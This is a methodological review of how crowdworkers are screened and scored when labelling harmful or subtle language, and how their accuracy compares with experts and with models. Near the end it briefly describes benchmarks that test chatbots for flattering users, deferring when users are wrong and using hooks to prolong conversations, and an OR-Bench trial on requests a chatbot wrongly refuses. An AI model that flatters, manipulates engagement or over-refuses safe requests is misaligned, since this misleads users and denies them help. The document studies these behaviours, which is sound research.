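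Zhang and colleagues lost the most workers. Candidates studied examples, summarized the instructions in their own words and then answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries. Only 26 of the 200 passed the attention check and made at most one mistake. They were invited to a second stage, which took about an hour and tested whether they could keep working reliably. Seven never accepted and another seven didn't finish, which left 12. More than half of those who had passed the first stage were thus lost because they dropped out, not because they answered wrongly. Both stages together cost $514, or about $43 for each remaining worker.

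### Hidden test questions during the task

Price and colleagues screened workers mainly with test comments, hiding one in each batch of seven comments. Workers had to keep their running accuracy on these tests, which the team called a "trustworthiness score", above 78 percent. When someone fell below that level, the team removed them, discarded all their earlier work and collected new judgments where necessary. The team chose 78 percent as a compromise after some trial runs, because a higher threshold would have meant discarding more finished work. The paper does not report how many workers the team removed.

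A running score is unreliable at first. If the rule applied from the first test comment, missing any of the first four would be enough for removal, and this would happen to about a third of workers whose true accuracy was 90 percent. The score becomes steadier as workers judge more test comments. Workers averaged about 416 judgments each, which would include roughly 60 test comments. Even then, the margin of error for a worker with a true accuracy of 80 percent would be about 10 percentage points.

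Price and colleagues also added real comments to their test comments to correct workers' habit of taking any humour for sarcasm and polite disagreement for dismissiveness. These comments served as negative controls, but their effect depends on their number, which the paper does not give. A worker who misread every control but made no other mistakes would fall below the threshold only if the controls made up at least 22 percent of the test comments.

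The team used very few test comments for the broader question of whether a comment belonged in a healthy conversation, and only extreme ones such as explicit abuse. It considered this question too open to justify removing workers over their answers. Alpha was lowest for this question, at 0.26, perhaps because there were so few tests, because the question was so open, or both. For subjective jobs, Appen suggests letting a test question accept several correct answers. This works when workers choose from a scale, but not for yes-or-no questions, where accepting both answers would let every worker pass.

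Dorner and colleagues included one check in every 11 pairs and made workers explain one of their answers in writing. If a worker failed the check or gave an incoherent explanation, a researcher reviewed the whole set by hand. The team discarded the set and did not pay the worker unless there was evidence that the worker had understood the task. They call the checks attention checks, but here they count as test questions because they require a judgment about the comments.

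*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people read posts about emotional distress, used attention checks. Three items in every 30 told participants which label to choose, and the researchers excluded the work of anyone who missed two of the three.

Ji and colleagues inspected finished work instead. They sampled at least 10 percent of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the sampled labels. For the first two weeks they rejected every batch, although the workers had already passed the 90 percent entry test. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent. Ji and colleagues attribute much of this rise to a change in the task. Workers had been judging safety and ranking the answers in a single step, but in the new version they first answered a series of yes-or-no questions about particular harms. The early failures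 may therefore have been due more to the instructions than to the workers, and stricter screening might not have prevented them.

### Removing answers after the task

Researchers can also judge workers by their answers to the real items, without any test questions. After their two disappointing batches, Rizoiu and colleagues calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other workers. They treated anyone below 25 percent as malicious and had the posts labelled again, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87 and 91 percent. For later batches they admitted only people who had matched the majority at least half the time on 20 or more earlier labels.

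This method catches some careless workers and misses others. In the final dataset, 77.9 percent of the posts are "neither", 17.7 percent are anti-Brexit and 4.5 percent are pro-Brexit. Someone who always answered "pro-Brexit" would match the majority about 5 percent of the time and be removed. Someone who chose among the three labels at random would match it 33 percent of the time, so they would not be counted as malicious but would not qualify for the later batches. Someone who always answered "neither" would match it 78 percent of the time and pass both cut-offs.

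The problem would be worse for subtle harm. Condescension was so rare in the Globe and Mail data that a worker who never flagged it would match the majority on almost 95 percent of the comments, and a more perceptive reader could easily score lower.

Rizoiu and colleagues also dropped every post on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, which raised overall agreement from 74.0 to 80.4 percent. This removes difficult posts rather than careless workers. It may be sensible for training data, but it would make a human baseline overstate how well the same people perform on ordinary posts.

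The procedures compare as follows.

| Study | Test items | Threshold | Workers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 10 before the task, then a further 10% | 70% | About 2% |
| Price and colleagues | 1 in every 7 comments | Above 78% | Not reported |
| Samory and colleagues | 5 before the task | 4 of 5 | Not reported |
| Dorner and colleagues | 10 before the task, then 1 in every 11 | 9 of 10 | Not reported |
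| Ji and colleagues | Entry test, then samples of finished work | 90% for both | About 65% at entry |
| *HarmThoughts* | Entry test on similar labels | Above 60% | 4 of 12 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 judgments and an attention check, then an hour of work | At most 1 mistake | 87% by the test, 94% in all |
| Rizoiu and colleagues | None; compared workers with the majority | 25%, later 50% | "A few" at first |

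### Whether higher agreement means better work

When Price and colleagues restricted their data to workers with increasingly high trust scores, agreement between workers, measured by alpha, rose steadily. They took this as some indication that the scores captured reliability. They may well be right, because people who answer at random agree with others only by chance, and removing them improves both agreement and accuracy.

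But agreement can also rise merely because the remaining workers are more alike. Suppose half the workers consider dry humour sarcastic and the other half do not. A test that removes either half will raise alpha among those who stay, whichever answer the researchers marked as correct. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to compare the trusted and less trusted workers on new comments, using reference labels from people who did not help write the test.

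Eight of the workers that Zhang and colleagues selected reached an alpha of 0.534 on a later task, while 276 workers who had only met the platform requirements reached 0.080. The rank correlation between the selected workers' ratings and experts' ratings on 50 randomly chosen questions was 0.03. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers might have matched the experts quite well or not at all. The screening produced consistent workers, but this result doesn't show whether they were right more often than the others.

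The team also selected workers afterwards with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each person's competence from everyone's answers. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increased alpha from 0.380 to 0.754. But it also cut the share of workers kept from 19.2 to 7.6 percent and left 12 of the 30 tasks with no answers. The match between these workers and the experts was just as uncertain.

People who usually give the right answer must agree with one another fairly often, so an alpha as low as 0.080 makes it unlikely that most of the unscreened group was doing accurate work. A rise from there to moderate agreement probably reflects better work, at least in part. Once the random answers are gone, a further increase is much harder to interpret.

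### How the mix of test questions changes behaviour

In the product search experiment by Le and colleagues, where the mix of test questions affected how workers answered the real ones, workers had many chances to learn. They had to judge 20 test results successfully before they could start or be paid, and then got five more test questions for every 20 search results. After each mistake, they read an explanation of the correct answer. Of the 255 people who opened the task, 149 did the training and 116 passed it, so 106 left before the training and 33 failed it.

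Workers' average accuracy rose from 69 percent in the version with the fewest "Not Matching" test questions to 79 percent in the version with the most. This is weaker evidence for making test questions resemble the real items than it appears, because about 83 percent of the real items were "Not Matching". A person who gave that answer every time, without looking at the products, would have been more accurate than the average worker in all five versions.

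In the version where 47 percent of the test questions were "Not Matching", workers correctly identified 77 percent of the non-matching products. Judging by the published averages, they also wrongly gave this answer for roughly 28 percent of the other products. When 84 percent of the test questions were "Not Matching", the two figures rose to 83 percent and about 37 percent. Both increases would be expected if workers had simply become more likely to give the common answer. Le and colleagues write that workers quickly notice such a skew, and that dishonest workers who notice it may give the common answer every time.

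A change in readiness doesn't fully explain these results. When only 8 percent of the test questions were "Not Matching", workers found fewer of the non-matching products than in the 47 percent version and also mislabelled more of the matching ones, about 34 percent. They may have learned the distinction less well because they saw so few non-matching examples. Some may also have done earlier runs of the task, in which about 80 percent of the items matched, and arrived with the wrong expectations.

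If these results carry over to harmful language, an even mix of harmful and harmless test questions would be the safest choice. However, product searches have fairly factual answers, and the effect might be weaker when workers get no explanation of their mistakes. None of the harmful-language studies in the table tested this by varying the mix of test questions.

### What papers report about harmless test items

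Five papers, by Wulczyn, Price, Samory, Dorner, Ji and their colleagues, each report a single threshold for overall accuracy in screening. None reports workers' accuracy on harmful and harmless test items separately, so readers cannot tell whether the workers who passed tended to flag too much or too little. Studies also often omit the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test, though Wulczyn and colleagues say their pool was balanced, and Breitfeller and colleagues give exact numbers for their microaggression study.

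Five papers are too few to establish how rare separate reporting is. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) audits how papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025 describe the people who label their data, but it cannot settle the question either, because it records the screening of crowdworkers as a single yes or no. A required approval rate of 95 percent is enough for a yes, so a study that tested its workers on harmless and harmful comments throughout the task would get the same code as one that only set a platform filter.

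## How crowdworkers perform against expert labels

Several studies that scored crowdworkers against trained annotators or experts report results separately for harmful and harmless items, or publish enough numbers to calculate them. One group of crowdworkers wrongly flagged 96 percent of the harmless items, and another wrongly flagged only about 10 percent. Differences in the workers, items and questions help explain why some groups flag far too many items.

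### A crowd that called almost everything sexist

The most extreme result comes from a short appendix to *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network that attracts far-right users. They defined sexist content as any explicit or implicit abuse of women based on their gender, including backhanded compliments such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished". Before labelling the dataset, they tested two groups of annotators on 200 entries with reference labels, 57 sexist and 143 not.

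The first group was 176 workers from an unnamed crowdsourcing service, with seven workers judging each entry. The majority vote was correct on 96 percent of the sexist entries (about 55 of 57) but only 4 percent of the others (about 6 of 143). Overall accuracy was about 30 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for never flagging anything. Balanced accuracy was 50 percent and d′ was about 0, because the majority labeled 96 percent of both the sexist and the non-sexist entries as sexist.

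Majority voting probably exaggerated the workers' tendency to flag entries. If each worker flagged 79 percent of entries and their answers were independent, a majority of seven workers would flag an entry 96 percent of the time. Even so, a worker who flags 79 percent of each kind of entry can't tell the two kinds apart.

The second group was 19 trained women, whose majority label was correct on 96 percent of the same 200 entries. Kirk and colleagues give only this overall figure, which implies about eight mistakes. Even if all eight were on harmless entries, the women's specificity would be about 94 percent. The gap between the trained women and the crowd was also wide in identifying the kind of sexism. With four categories, the trained women were right on 84 percent of the sexist entries and the crowd on 28 percent. With 11 finer types, the figures were 72 and 14 percent.

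Every annotator in the trained group had to pass a 200-entry screening test, apparently on this same set, so the team had selected the women partly for doing well on the entries that produced their score. This favours them in the comparison, but selection alone can't explain a gap of 90 percentage points in specificity. The women also had detailed guidelines and earlier experience with hate speech, and were paid £16 an hour. The trial doesn't show which of these mattered most. The paper reports no screening, pay or instructions for the crowd. Each worker gave only about eight answers on average, which left little time to learn the task.

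### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

A study that reports only accuracy can hide a crowd's tendency to favor one label. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) uses 19,422 videos, collected mostly from searches and channels likely to contain harmful material. Ten trained communication students supplied the reference labels, one student per video. Three Mechanical Turk workers also judged each video, as did OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which received 15 still images and the accompanying text. The study covers much more than subtle language, since its six types of harm include gambling, clickbait and graphic violence.

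The crowd's majority and the model both agreed with the students on 66 percent of the videos, but they made different mistakes.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 74.9% | 29.0% | 66% | 52% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.1% | 74.9% | 66% | 70% |

The crowd flagged 75 percent of the harmful videos and 71 percent of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Its d′ was 0.12, compared with 1.03 for the model. The crowd matched the model's accuracy only because about 80 percent of the videos were harmful, so flagging most videos was usually correct. Flagging every video would have been 81 percent accurate, better than either the crowd or the model.

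Jo and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 1,660 of the videos. Balanced accuracy was 64 percent for GPT-5-mini, 69 percent for Gemini-3-flash-lite, and 51 percent for the crowd.

Some of the crowd's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the reference labels. When two students judged the same videos, they agreed 88 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.37 because most of the videos were harmful. The students later had more training, but one student's opinion is still a weak standard for deciding that a borderline video is harmless.

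### When the raters help set the answers

Reference labels are harder to interpret when the people being scored helped to produce them. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) wanted to find requests that look dangerous but that a chatbot should answer. In a trial, three workers from the data-labelling company Scale AI and one expert, an author of the paper, judged whether each of 100 requests was safe. A panel of three language models also voted on each request. The published percentages imply that 25 requests were harmful and 75 were safe.

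| | Harmful requests flagged | Safe requests left unflagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 80% | 73% | 75% |
| Worker 2 | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| Worker 3 | 68% | 72% | 71% |
| Expert | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Panel of models | 84% | 96% | 93% |

These workers made both kinds of error at similar rates, missing 20 to 32 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagging 23 to 28 percent of the safe ones. For example, they considered the safe request "List some controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly" illegal. Cui and colleagues put this down to a lack of knowledge, since lawful answers include day trading and investing in cryptocurrency.

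The reference label, however, was the majority of five votes, one each from the three workers, the expert and the panel. Each rater's own vote therefore counted toward the label used to grade them, which raises everyone's score. Five people flipping coins would each match their own majority about 69 percent of the time, because a rater's vote decides the majority whenever the other four split evenly.

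The method also favors raters who tend to agree with each other. When the expert and the panel gave the same answer, they were marked correct if even one worker agreed. In the trial, the workers were further from the group's consensus than the expert was, but measuring the workers' accuracy fairly would require labels from people outside the group.

### Crowds that came close to the experts

Some crowds agree with experts fairly well. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Workers had to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, a distinction much like the one between condescension and disagreement. The team recruited eight people through Prolific and kept six after a 50-item qualification test. Three or six of them judged each comment in the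 evaluation set.

An independent expert then judged 120 of these comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the majority on 88.3 percent. The crowd had marked 38 comments as anti-immigrant and the expert marked 36. These totals imply that both marked 30 of the same comments, and that the 14 disagreements were 8 comments marked only by the crowd and 6 marked only by the expert.

| | Expert: anti-immigrant | Expert: not | Total |
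|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: anti-immigrant | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Crowd: not | 6 | 76 | 82 |
| Total | 36 | 84 | 120 |

The crowd identified 30 of the 36 comments that the expert labeled hostile, a sensitivity of 83 percent, and 76 of the 84 that the expert labeled not hostile, a specificity of 90 percent. The sample overrepresented comments that the crowd had marked as hostile. Weighting it to match the full evaluation set gives estimates of about 75 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity. If anything, the crowd was slightly too cautious.

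The expert and the crowd disagreed mostly on comments that had also divided the workers. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3 percent of the comments the workers had labelled unanimously, but on 71.8 percent of the rest. These results come from only one expert and six workers, so a different group might do noticeably better or worse.

Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) found similar results with a larger panel of experts. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, they compared the majority labels of five crowdworkers with those of three experts, who were the authors themselves. The annotators labeled Reddit comments and thread titles for language that inappropriately targeted a person or group, and could read the earlier comments in the conversation. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of majority labels was 0.58. The experts' average agreement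 with one another was also 0.58, so the crowd's majority agreed with the experts' majority about as well as one expert agreed with another.

*Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (2025), a companion paper by the same team, reports that the crowd flagged 141 of 248 comments and titles and the experts flagged 136. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the crowd caught 113 of the experts' 136 (a sensitivity of 83 percent) and wrongly flagged 28 of the other 112 (a specificity of 75 percent). For inappropriate language, which mostly meant swearing and slurs, the crowd flagged 83 of 209 comments and the experts flagged 103, so the crowd missed at least 20 that the experts had flagged.

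### Subtle posts that workers miss

Workers can also miss subtle harm more often than they mistake harmless posts for harmful ones. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 Mechanical Turk workers to moderate 30 social media posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The team drew the difficult posts from examples that an automatic classifier had got wrong, and two authors picked those they considered hard but unambiguous.

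The toxic posts relied on stereotypes rather than insults. One asked whether "one of the boys" could carry something because it was too heavy for the listener. Another was "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!" Many of the harmless posts were angry and full of swearing, such as a complaint about a rainy autumn. These posts are useful for identifying workers who equate swearing with harm, but not workers who mistake polite disagreement for contempt.

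Workers chose among four labels, from allowing a post to blocking it. Without help, they picked the correct label for 85.4 percent of the easy posts, 56.0 percent of the difficult harmless posts and 44.1 percent of the subtly toxic ones. Some mistakes were only about severity, but about 60 percent of the unaided workers failed to flag a post that said a transgender person was "biologically" still a man.

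The team randomly gave other workers explanations of what each post implied. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy to 51.3 percent on the subtly toxic posts and 63.7 percent on the difficult harmless ones. Explanations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, raised accuracy to 46.5 percent on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it to 53.9 percent on the harmless ones. One reason for these mixed results is that the model often misinterpreted posts. For the joke "alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", its explanation described the post as being about two unrelated websites and omitted the suggestion that people there marry their relatives. Only 39.8 percent of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who read none.

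The expert explanations were always correct, and for toxic posts they named the targeted group and spelled out the stereotype. A worker who followed them would have separated every toxic post from every harmless one. But when Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues reduced the four labels to toxic or not, they found that workers who saw the explanations had still called 36 percent of the subtly toxic posts harmless. Some may have skipped the explanation, but others probably understood the stereotype and thought it too mild to count as toxic.

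The following table summarizes the human results. Figures for the TikTok and Reddit studies come from the calculations above.

| Study | Whose answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, sexism | Majority of 7 | 96% | 4% | 50% |
| Jo and colleagues, videos | Majority of 3 | 75% | 29% | 52% |
| Cui and colleagues, requests | Single workers | 68–80% | 72–77% | 70–79% |
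| Hakimi and colleagues, hostility to immigrants | Majority of 3 or 6 | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| Barbarestani and colleagues, targeting | Majority of 5 | 83% | 75% | 79% |
| Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, difficult posts | Single workers with expert explanations | 64% | 80% | 72% |

Only the first two crowds flagged most of the harmless items. Both also had a d′ close to 0, meaning they barely distinguished harmful items from harmless ones, so a low threshold for flagging can't be the whole explanation.

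### Careless work and weak screening

Careless work would produce a d′ near 0. Kirk and colleagues found roughly the results that workers would get by usually answering "harmful" without reading, and they mention nothing that would have kept such workers out.

The YouTube study did screen its workers. Jo and colleagues required an approval rate above 95 percent and "Master" status, which Amazon gave to workers with strong records. Workers also had to rewrite the six types of harm and classify five videos with at most one mistake. About 94 percent passed. Someone flipping a coin would fail this test 81 percent of the time, so few workers can have been guessing when they took it. But like the five-sentence test that Samory and colleagues used, it could admit someone who flagged everything. Workers, who were paid $2 per 25 videos, might also have been less careful after the test.

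The workers agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Their descriptions of themselves were also so unusual that Jo and colleagues wondered whether many were untruthful.

The TikTok study had stricter screening and much better results. One of the two people removed had failed attention checks. The other had passed them but agreed little with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). The six who remained each judged more than 1,300 comments, so they also had far more practice than the workers in the other studies. Hakimi and colleagues did not have the expert score a comparable unscreened group, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to screening.

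### Harmless items that look harmful

Crowds also do worse when the harmless items resemble harmful ones. In the main YouTube study, many harmless videos came from searches for harmful material or from channels known for it. A search for "suicide", for instance, could return a video about prevention. Jo and colleagues ran a second test in which the harmless videos came from searches such as "nature walk" and "python". The crowd's specificity rose from 29 to 85 percent, while its sensitivity barely changed, going from 75 to 73 percent.

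A higher threshold can't explain this result, because it would have made workers miss many more harmful videos. The most likely explanation is that the new harmless videos were easier to recognize. But the team had also tripled the pay to $6, so more careful work may have contributed. The mix of videos had changed too. The sample started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless videos, but the published accuracies imply that only about 38 percent of the videos included in the scores were harmful. The changed mix also explains why the model had higher accuracy than the crowd (83.7 percent versus 80.4 percent) even though both had a balanced accuracy of 79 percent.

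The second test shows how much a crowd's specificity depends on which harmless videos are used as controls. The first test suggests that these workers flag most of the harmless videos a moderator would find difficult, but a researcher who used only nature walks as controls would conclude that they rarely flag harmless videos.

Difficult harmless entries may also have contributed to the result on sexism. Kirk and colleagues drew their dataset largely from comments with sexist keywords, words about women or high scores from automatic classifiers, and half of it came from forums known for hostility to women. They call the 200-entry test challenging, but the trained women made few mistakes on it, so it was possible to recognize the harmless entries.

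### Questions that announce a search for harm

People may see more harm when a task tells them to look for it. The YouTube task's title included a warning about harmful content, and workers had to describe six types of harm before they started. The workers who judged sexism also had to sort entries into four categories and 11 types, and such a long list could lead them to expect sexism in most entries.

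None of these studies tested this by giving randomly chosen workers a more neutral question. The second YouTube test suggests any such effect has limits, because workers judging whether videos were harmful still left most of the obviously harmless ones unflagged.

The TikTok study offers better evidence that wording matters in general. In a first trial, ten workers judged only whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, and the team noticed that workers were inconsistent about where criticism of policy became hostility. Hakimi and colleagues then asked two questions instead, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In the next trial, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49. The written guidelines were the same, but the workers were new and the least consistent of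 them had already left, so the higher agreement can't be attributed entirely to the new questions. Higher agreement also doesn't show that workers wrongly flagged fewer comments.

The team made a similar change for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rated the same 25,974 comments both ways. The model flagged 30.2 percent of them with a single question and 21.8 percent with two. But the definition also changed. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policy as anti-immigrant, while the two-question prompt did not explicitly do so. The narrower definition may explain much of the drop.

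### How rare harm changes judgments

The share of harmful items can raise or lower people's threshold for calling something harmful. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how people check identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which participants judged dots ranging from mostly blue to mostly purple. After blue dots became rare, participants were more likely to call purplish dots blue. Levari and colleagues found a similar effect with threatening facial expressions. By analogy, a worker who rarely sees real condescension might start to find it in ordinary disagreement.

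Other research usually finds the reverse. As *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains, people typically become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, so they miss more of them. Feedback seems to affect which of the two happens. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. Those who received feedback became more cautious about reporting disease when it was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and there was a slight but not statistically significant trend towards a wider concept of disease.

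Feedback made people more cautious, much as workers in Le and colleagues' product search experiment moved towards the more common answer. When harm is rare in a crowdworker study, correcting workers on test questions might therefore make them miss more of it, while giving no corrections might make them slightly too suspicious. But these experiments used dots, faces and medical images, and the effect on judgments of language could be weaker or stronger.

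A widening concept is unlikely to explain why the two crowds flagged most of the harmless items. In the sexism trial, sexist entries were not rare, at 28.5 percent, and a typical worker gave only eight answers and so had little chance to notice the rate. In the YouTube study, about 80 percent of the videos were harmful, so Levari and colleagues' finding would predict a narrower concept of harm. The TikTok workers saw a long series of comments, a minority of them hostile, and still left most of the harmless ones unflagged.

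### Different standards

Some apparent mistakes come from people applying a different standard. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) summarizes a study by Waseem, which found that amateurs label more text as hateful than experts do, even after both groups receive training. If training doesn't remove the difference, carelessness is probably not its only cause.

Standards can also differ over which harms count. Kirk and colleagues found that about 14 percent of the non-sexist entries in their full dataset contained abuse of other groups, such as racism. A worker who flagged one of these would be wrong about sexism but right that the entry was abusive. If the 200 test entries were similar, such entries could explain only a small part of the crowd's errors.

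One of the TikTok workers seems to have applied a different standard from the other five. This worker marked 37 percent of all comments as anti-immigrant, while the others marked between 17 and 28 percent. The extra flags were concentrated in a few topics, whereas carelessness or general suspicion should have produced them across all topics. The worker's rate was 40 percentage points above the others' average on comments about welfare and economic competition, but only about one point above it on comments cheering for the far-right party AfD. The worker seems to have counted complaints about the cost of immigration as hostility towards immigrants.

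The expert took a narrower view and described one group of comments as taking a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". By that standard, many of the worker's extra flags would be errors, but someone who thinks that blaming immigrants for economic problems is itself hostile could defend them. The study's second question listed the "attribution of social or economic problems" as a form of negative portrayal.

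## Direct comparisons of models with crowdworkers

Whether a model beats crowdworkers depends partly on how many workers it is compared with, because a group's combined answer is usually better than one person's. The result also depends on whether researchers score the model and the workers against reference labels or only check whether the model agrees with people as often as people agree with one another.

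### Counting how many workers a model can match

Wulczyn and colleagues wanted a model that could label personal attacks in 63 million Wikipedia comments in place of crowdworkers, so they measured how large a group of workers the model could replace. They call this method annotator-ensemble baselining.

The team collected 20 answers for each of 8,000 comments. Half the comments were a random sample, and half came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For each comment, the team randomly chose ten answers as the reference and used between one and ten of the others as a prediction. For example, if two of three predicting workers saw an attack, the group's score was 0.67. The team scored the groups and the model against the same references, repeated the process 25 times with new random splits, and averaged the results.

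They used two measures. For AUC, the reference was the majority answer of the ten workers. For Spearman's rank correlation, it was the share of the ten who said the comment contained an attack. The correlation is 1 if the predictions put the comments in the same order as the reference.

| Who predicts | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 workers | 0.955 | 0.648 |
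| 5 workers | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| 7 workers | 0.978 | 0.699 |
| 10 workers | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Model | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The model matched five workers on AUC but was only slightly better than three on rank correlation. Wulczyn and colleagues claimed the lower number. The two results differ because AUC only measures whether the model ranks attacks above other comments, while rank correlation also measures how well it predicts how divided the workers were.

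A model with a high AUC can still make many mistakes when it has to answer yes or no. The team chose a threshold at which the model flagged as many comments as the crowd did. On randomly chosen comments, it caught 63 percent of the attacks, and 63 percent of its flags were correct. More than a third of its flags were wrong despite a specificity of 99.7 percent, because only about 1 in 100 comments was an attack.

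### One worker against a model

Price and colleagues adapted the method for subtler language, with fewer answers per comment. They scored one held-out worker and BERT against the combined answer of the other workers, repeated this five times and averaged the results. BERT had a higher AUC than the held-out worker on six of the seven questions, all except sarcasm.

However, AUC treats the two differently. A worker who answers yes or no has an AUC equal to their balanced accuracy, as the first section mentioned. To see why, suppose the worker has sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, and judges one random harmful comment and one random harmless one. The worker ranks them correctly by flagging only the harmful one, which has probability *st*. The two comments tie if the worker flags both, with probability *s*(1 − *t*), or neither, with probability (1 − *s*)*t*. Since a tie counts as half,

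AUC = *st* + ½[*s*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *s*)*t*] = (*s* + *t*) / 2

BERT scores every comment on a continuous scale, so it has almost no ties and its AUC reflects its whole ranking. Signal detection theory can show the size of this advantage. If the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread, a rater who reports the full strength of the evidence has an AUC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The same rater answering yes or no at the best threshold has a balanced accuracy of Φ(d′/2). With a d′ of 1.5, the AUC is 0.86 and the balanced accuracy is 0.77, although the rater's skill is the same.

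The last column below uses these formulas to estimate what BERT would have scored if it had also answered yes or no.

| Question | One worker | BERT, full ranking | BERT, yes or no (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Condescending | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Dismissive | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Unfair generalisation | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Hostile | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
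| Sarcastic | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Unhealthy overall | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

BERT no longer leads on condescension and falls behind the worker on generalisations, but it stays ahead on antagonism, dismissiveness and the overall question. These are rough estimates, since real scores may not follow normal curves. They also give BERT the best possible threshold, while the workers used whatever thresholds they happened to have. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking workers to rate each comment on a scale, or by comparing yes-or-no answers from both BERT and the workers.

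A single worker scored 0.885 on personal attacks but only 0.62 to 0.76 on these questions. Subtle language is harder to judge, but the reference was also weaker because it came from two to four other workers rather than ten. Mistakes in the reference lower everyone's score.

### Why a model can beat the crowd that trained it

A model trained on a crowd's labels can outscore every member of the crowd without understanding harm any better than they do. Each worker's answer reflects what most people would say, plus that worker's own habits and mistakes. A model trained on thousands of workers' answers mostly learns what most people would say, because individual habits and mistakes rarely repeat across workers. This raises its score when the reference label is also a crowd's majority answer.

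Suppose that for every comment, 80 percent of workers would give one answer and 20 percent the other, and that the reference is the majority answer of ten workers, with a coin flip to settle ties. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the reference 98 percent of the time. A single worker matches it 79 percent of the time, the majority of three workers 88 percent, and the majority of five 92 percent. The model therefore scores higher than the majority of five workers, even if the popular answer is wrong.

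The Wikipedia model shows that matching crowdworkers can require little understanding of language. Its AUC matched that of five people, although it was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, and its only input was which short strings of characters appeared in a comment. It had no information about word order beyond those strings or about the rest of the conversation. Wulczyn and colleagues also found that their models predicted the majority's answer better when trained on the share of workers who saw an attack instead of on the majority vote. They acknowledged that their 4,053 workers might understand "personal attack" differently from the Wikipedia community.

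Current language models usually answer from a prompt, without training on labels from the crowd they are compared with, so they lack the advantage of having learned that crowd's habits. They may still have learned from other text what most people would say, and scoring against a majority label can therefore favour them too.

### Agreement with people as the standard

When no reference label is convincing, researchers often ask whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to the model it uses as a judge. The benchmark tests whether chatbots flatter users, defer to them when they are wrong, pose as a substitute for human relationships or use hooks to prolong a conversation. Chatbots reply to 969 opening messages based on real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February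 2026, decides whether each reply breaks particular rules.

To check the judge, six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, with two people assigned to each reply. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about crowdworkers. The two people assigned to each reply agreed in 88.9 percent of cases (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them in 86.7 percent of comparisons (kappa 0.71). Huang and colleagues concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

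The percentages also imply that the judge contradicted both annotators on seven of the 90 replies. The annotators gave the same answer for 80 replies and different answers for ten. On each of those ten, the judge agreed with one annotator, which accounts for ten of its 156 matches. The other 146 matches come from the 80 replies where the annotators agreed. On each of these the judge matched either both annotators or neither, so it matched both on 73.

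A second study, with 20 replies for each of nine rules, found a wider gap. The annotators agreed with each other 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.73) and with the judge 82.2 percent of the time (kappa 0.65). By the same arithmetic, the judge contradicted both annotators on 20 of the 156 replies where they agreed. The gap was widest for flattery, where the annotators agreed with each other on 90 percent of replies but the judge agreed with them on only 70 percent. That figure is imprecise because it rests on so few replies, but two other models did worse, at 65 percent each. These models seem to judge excessive praise differently from the way people do.

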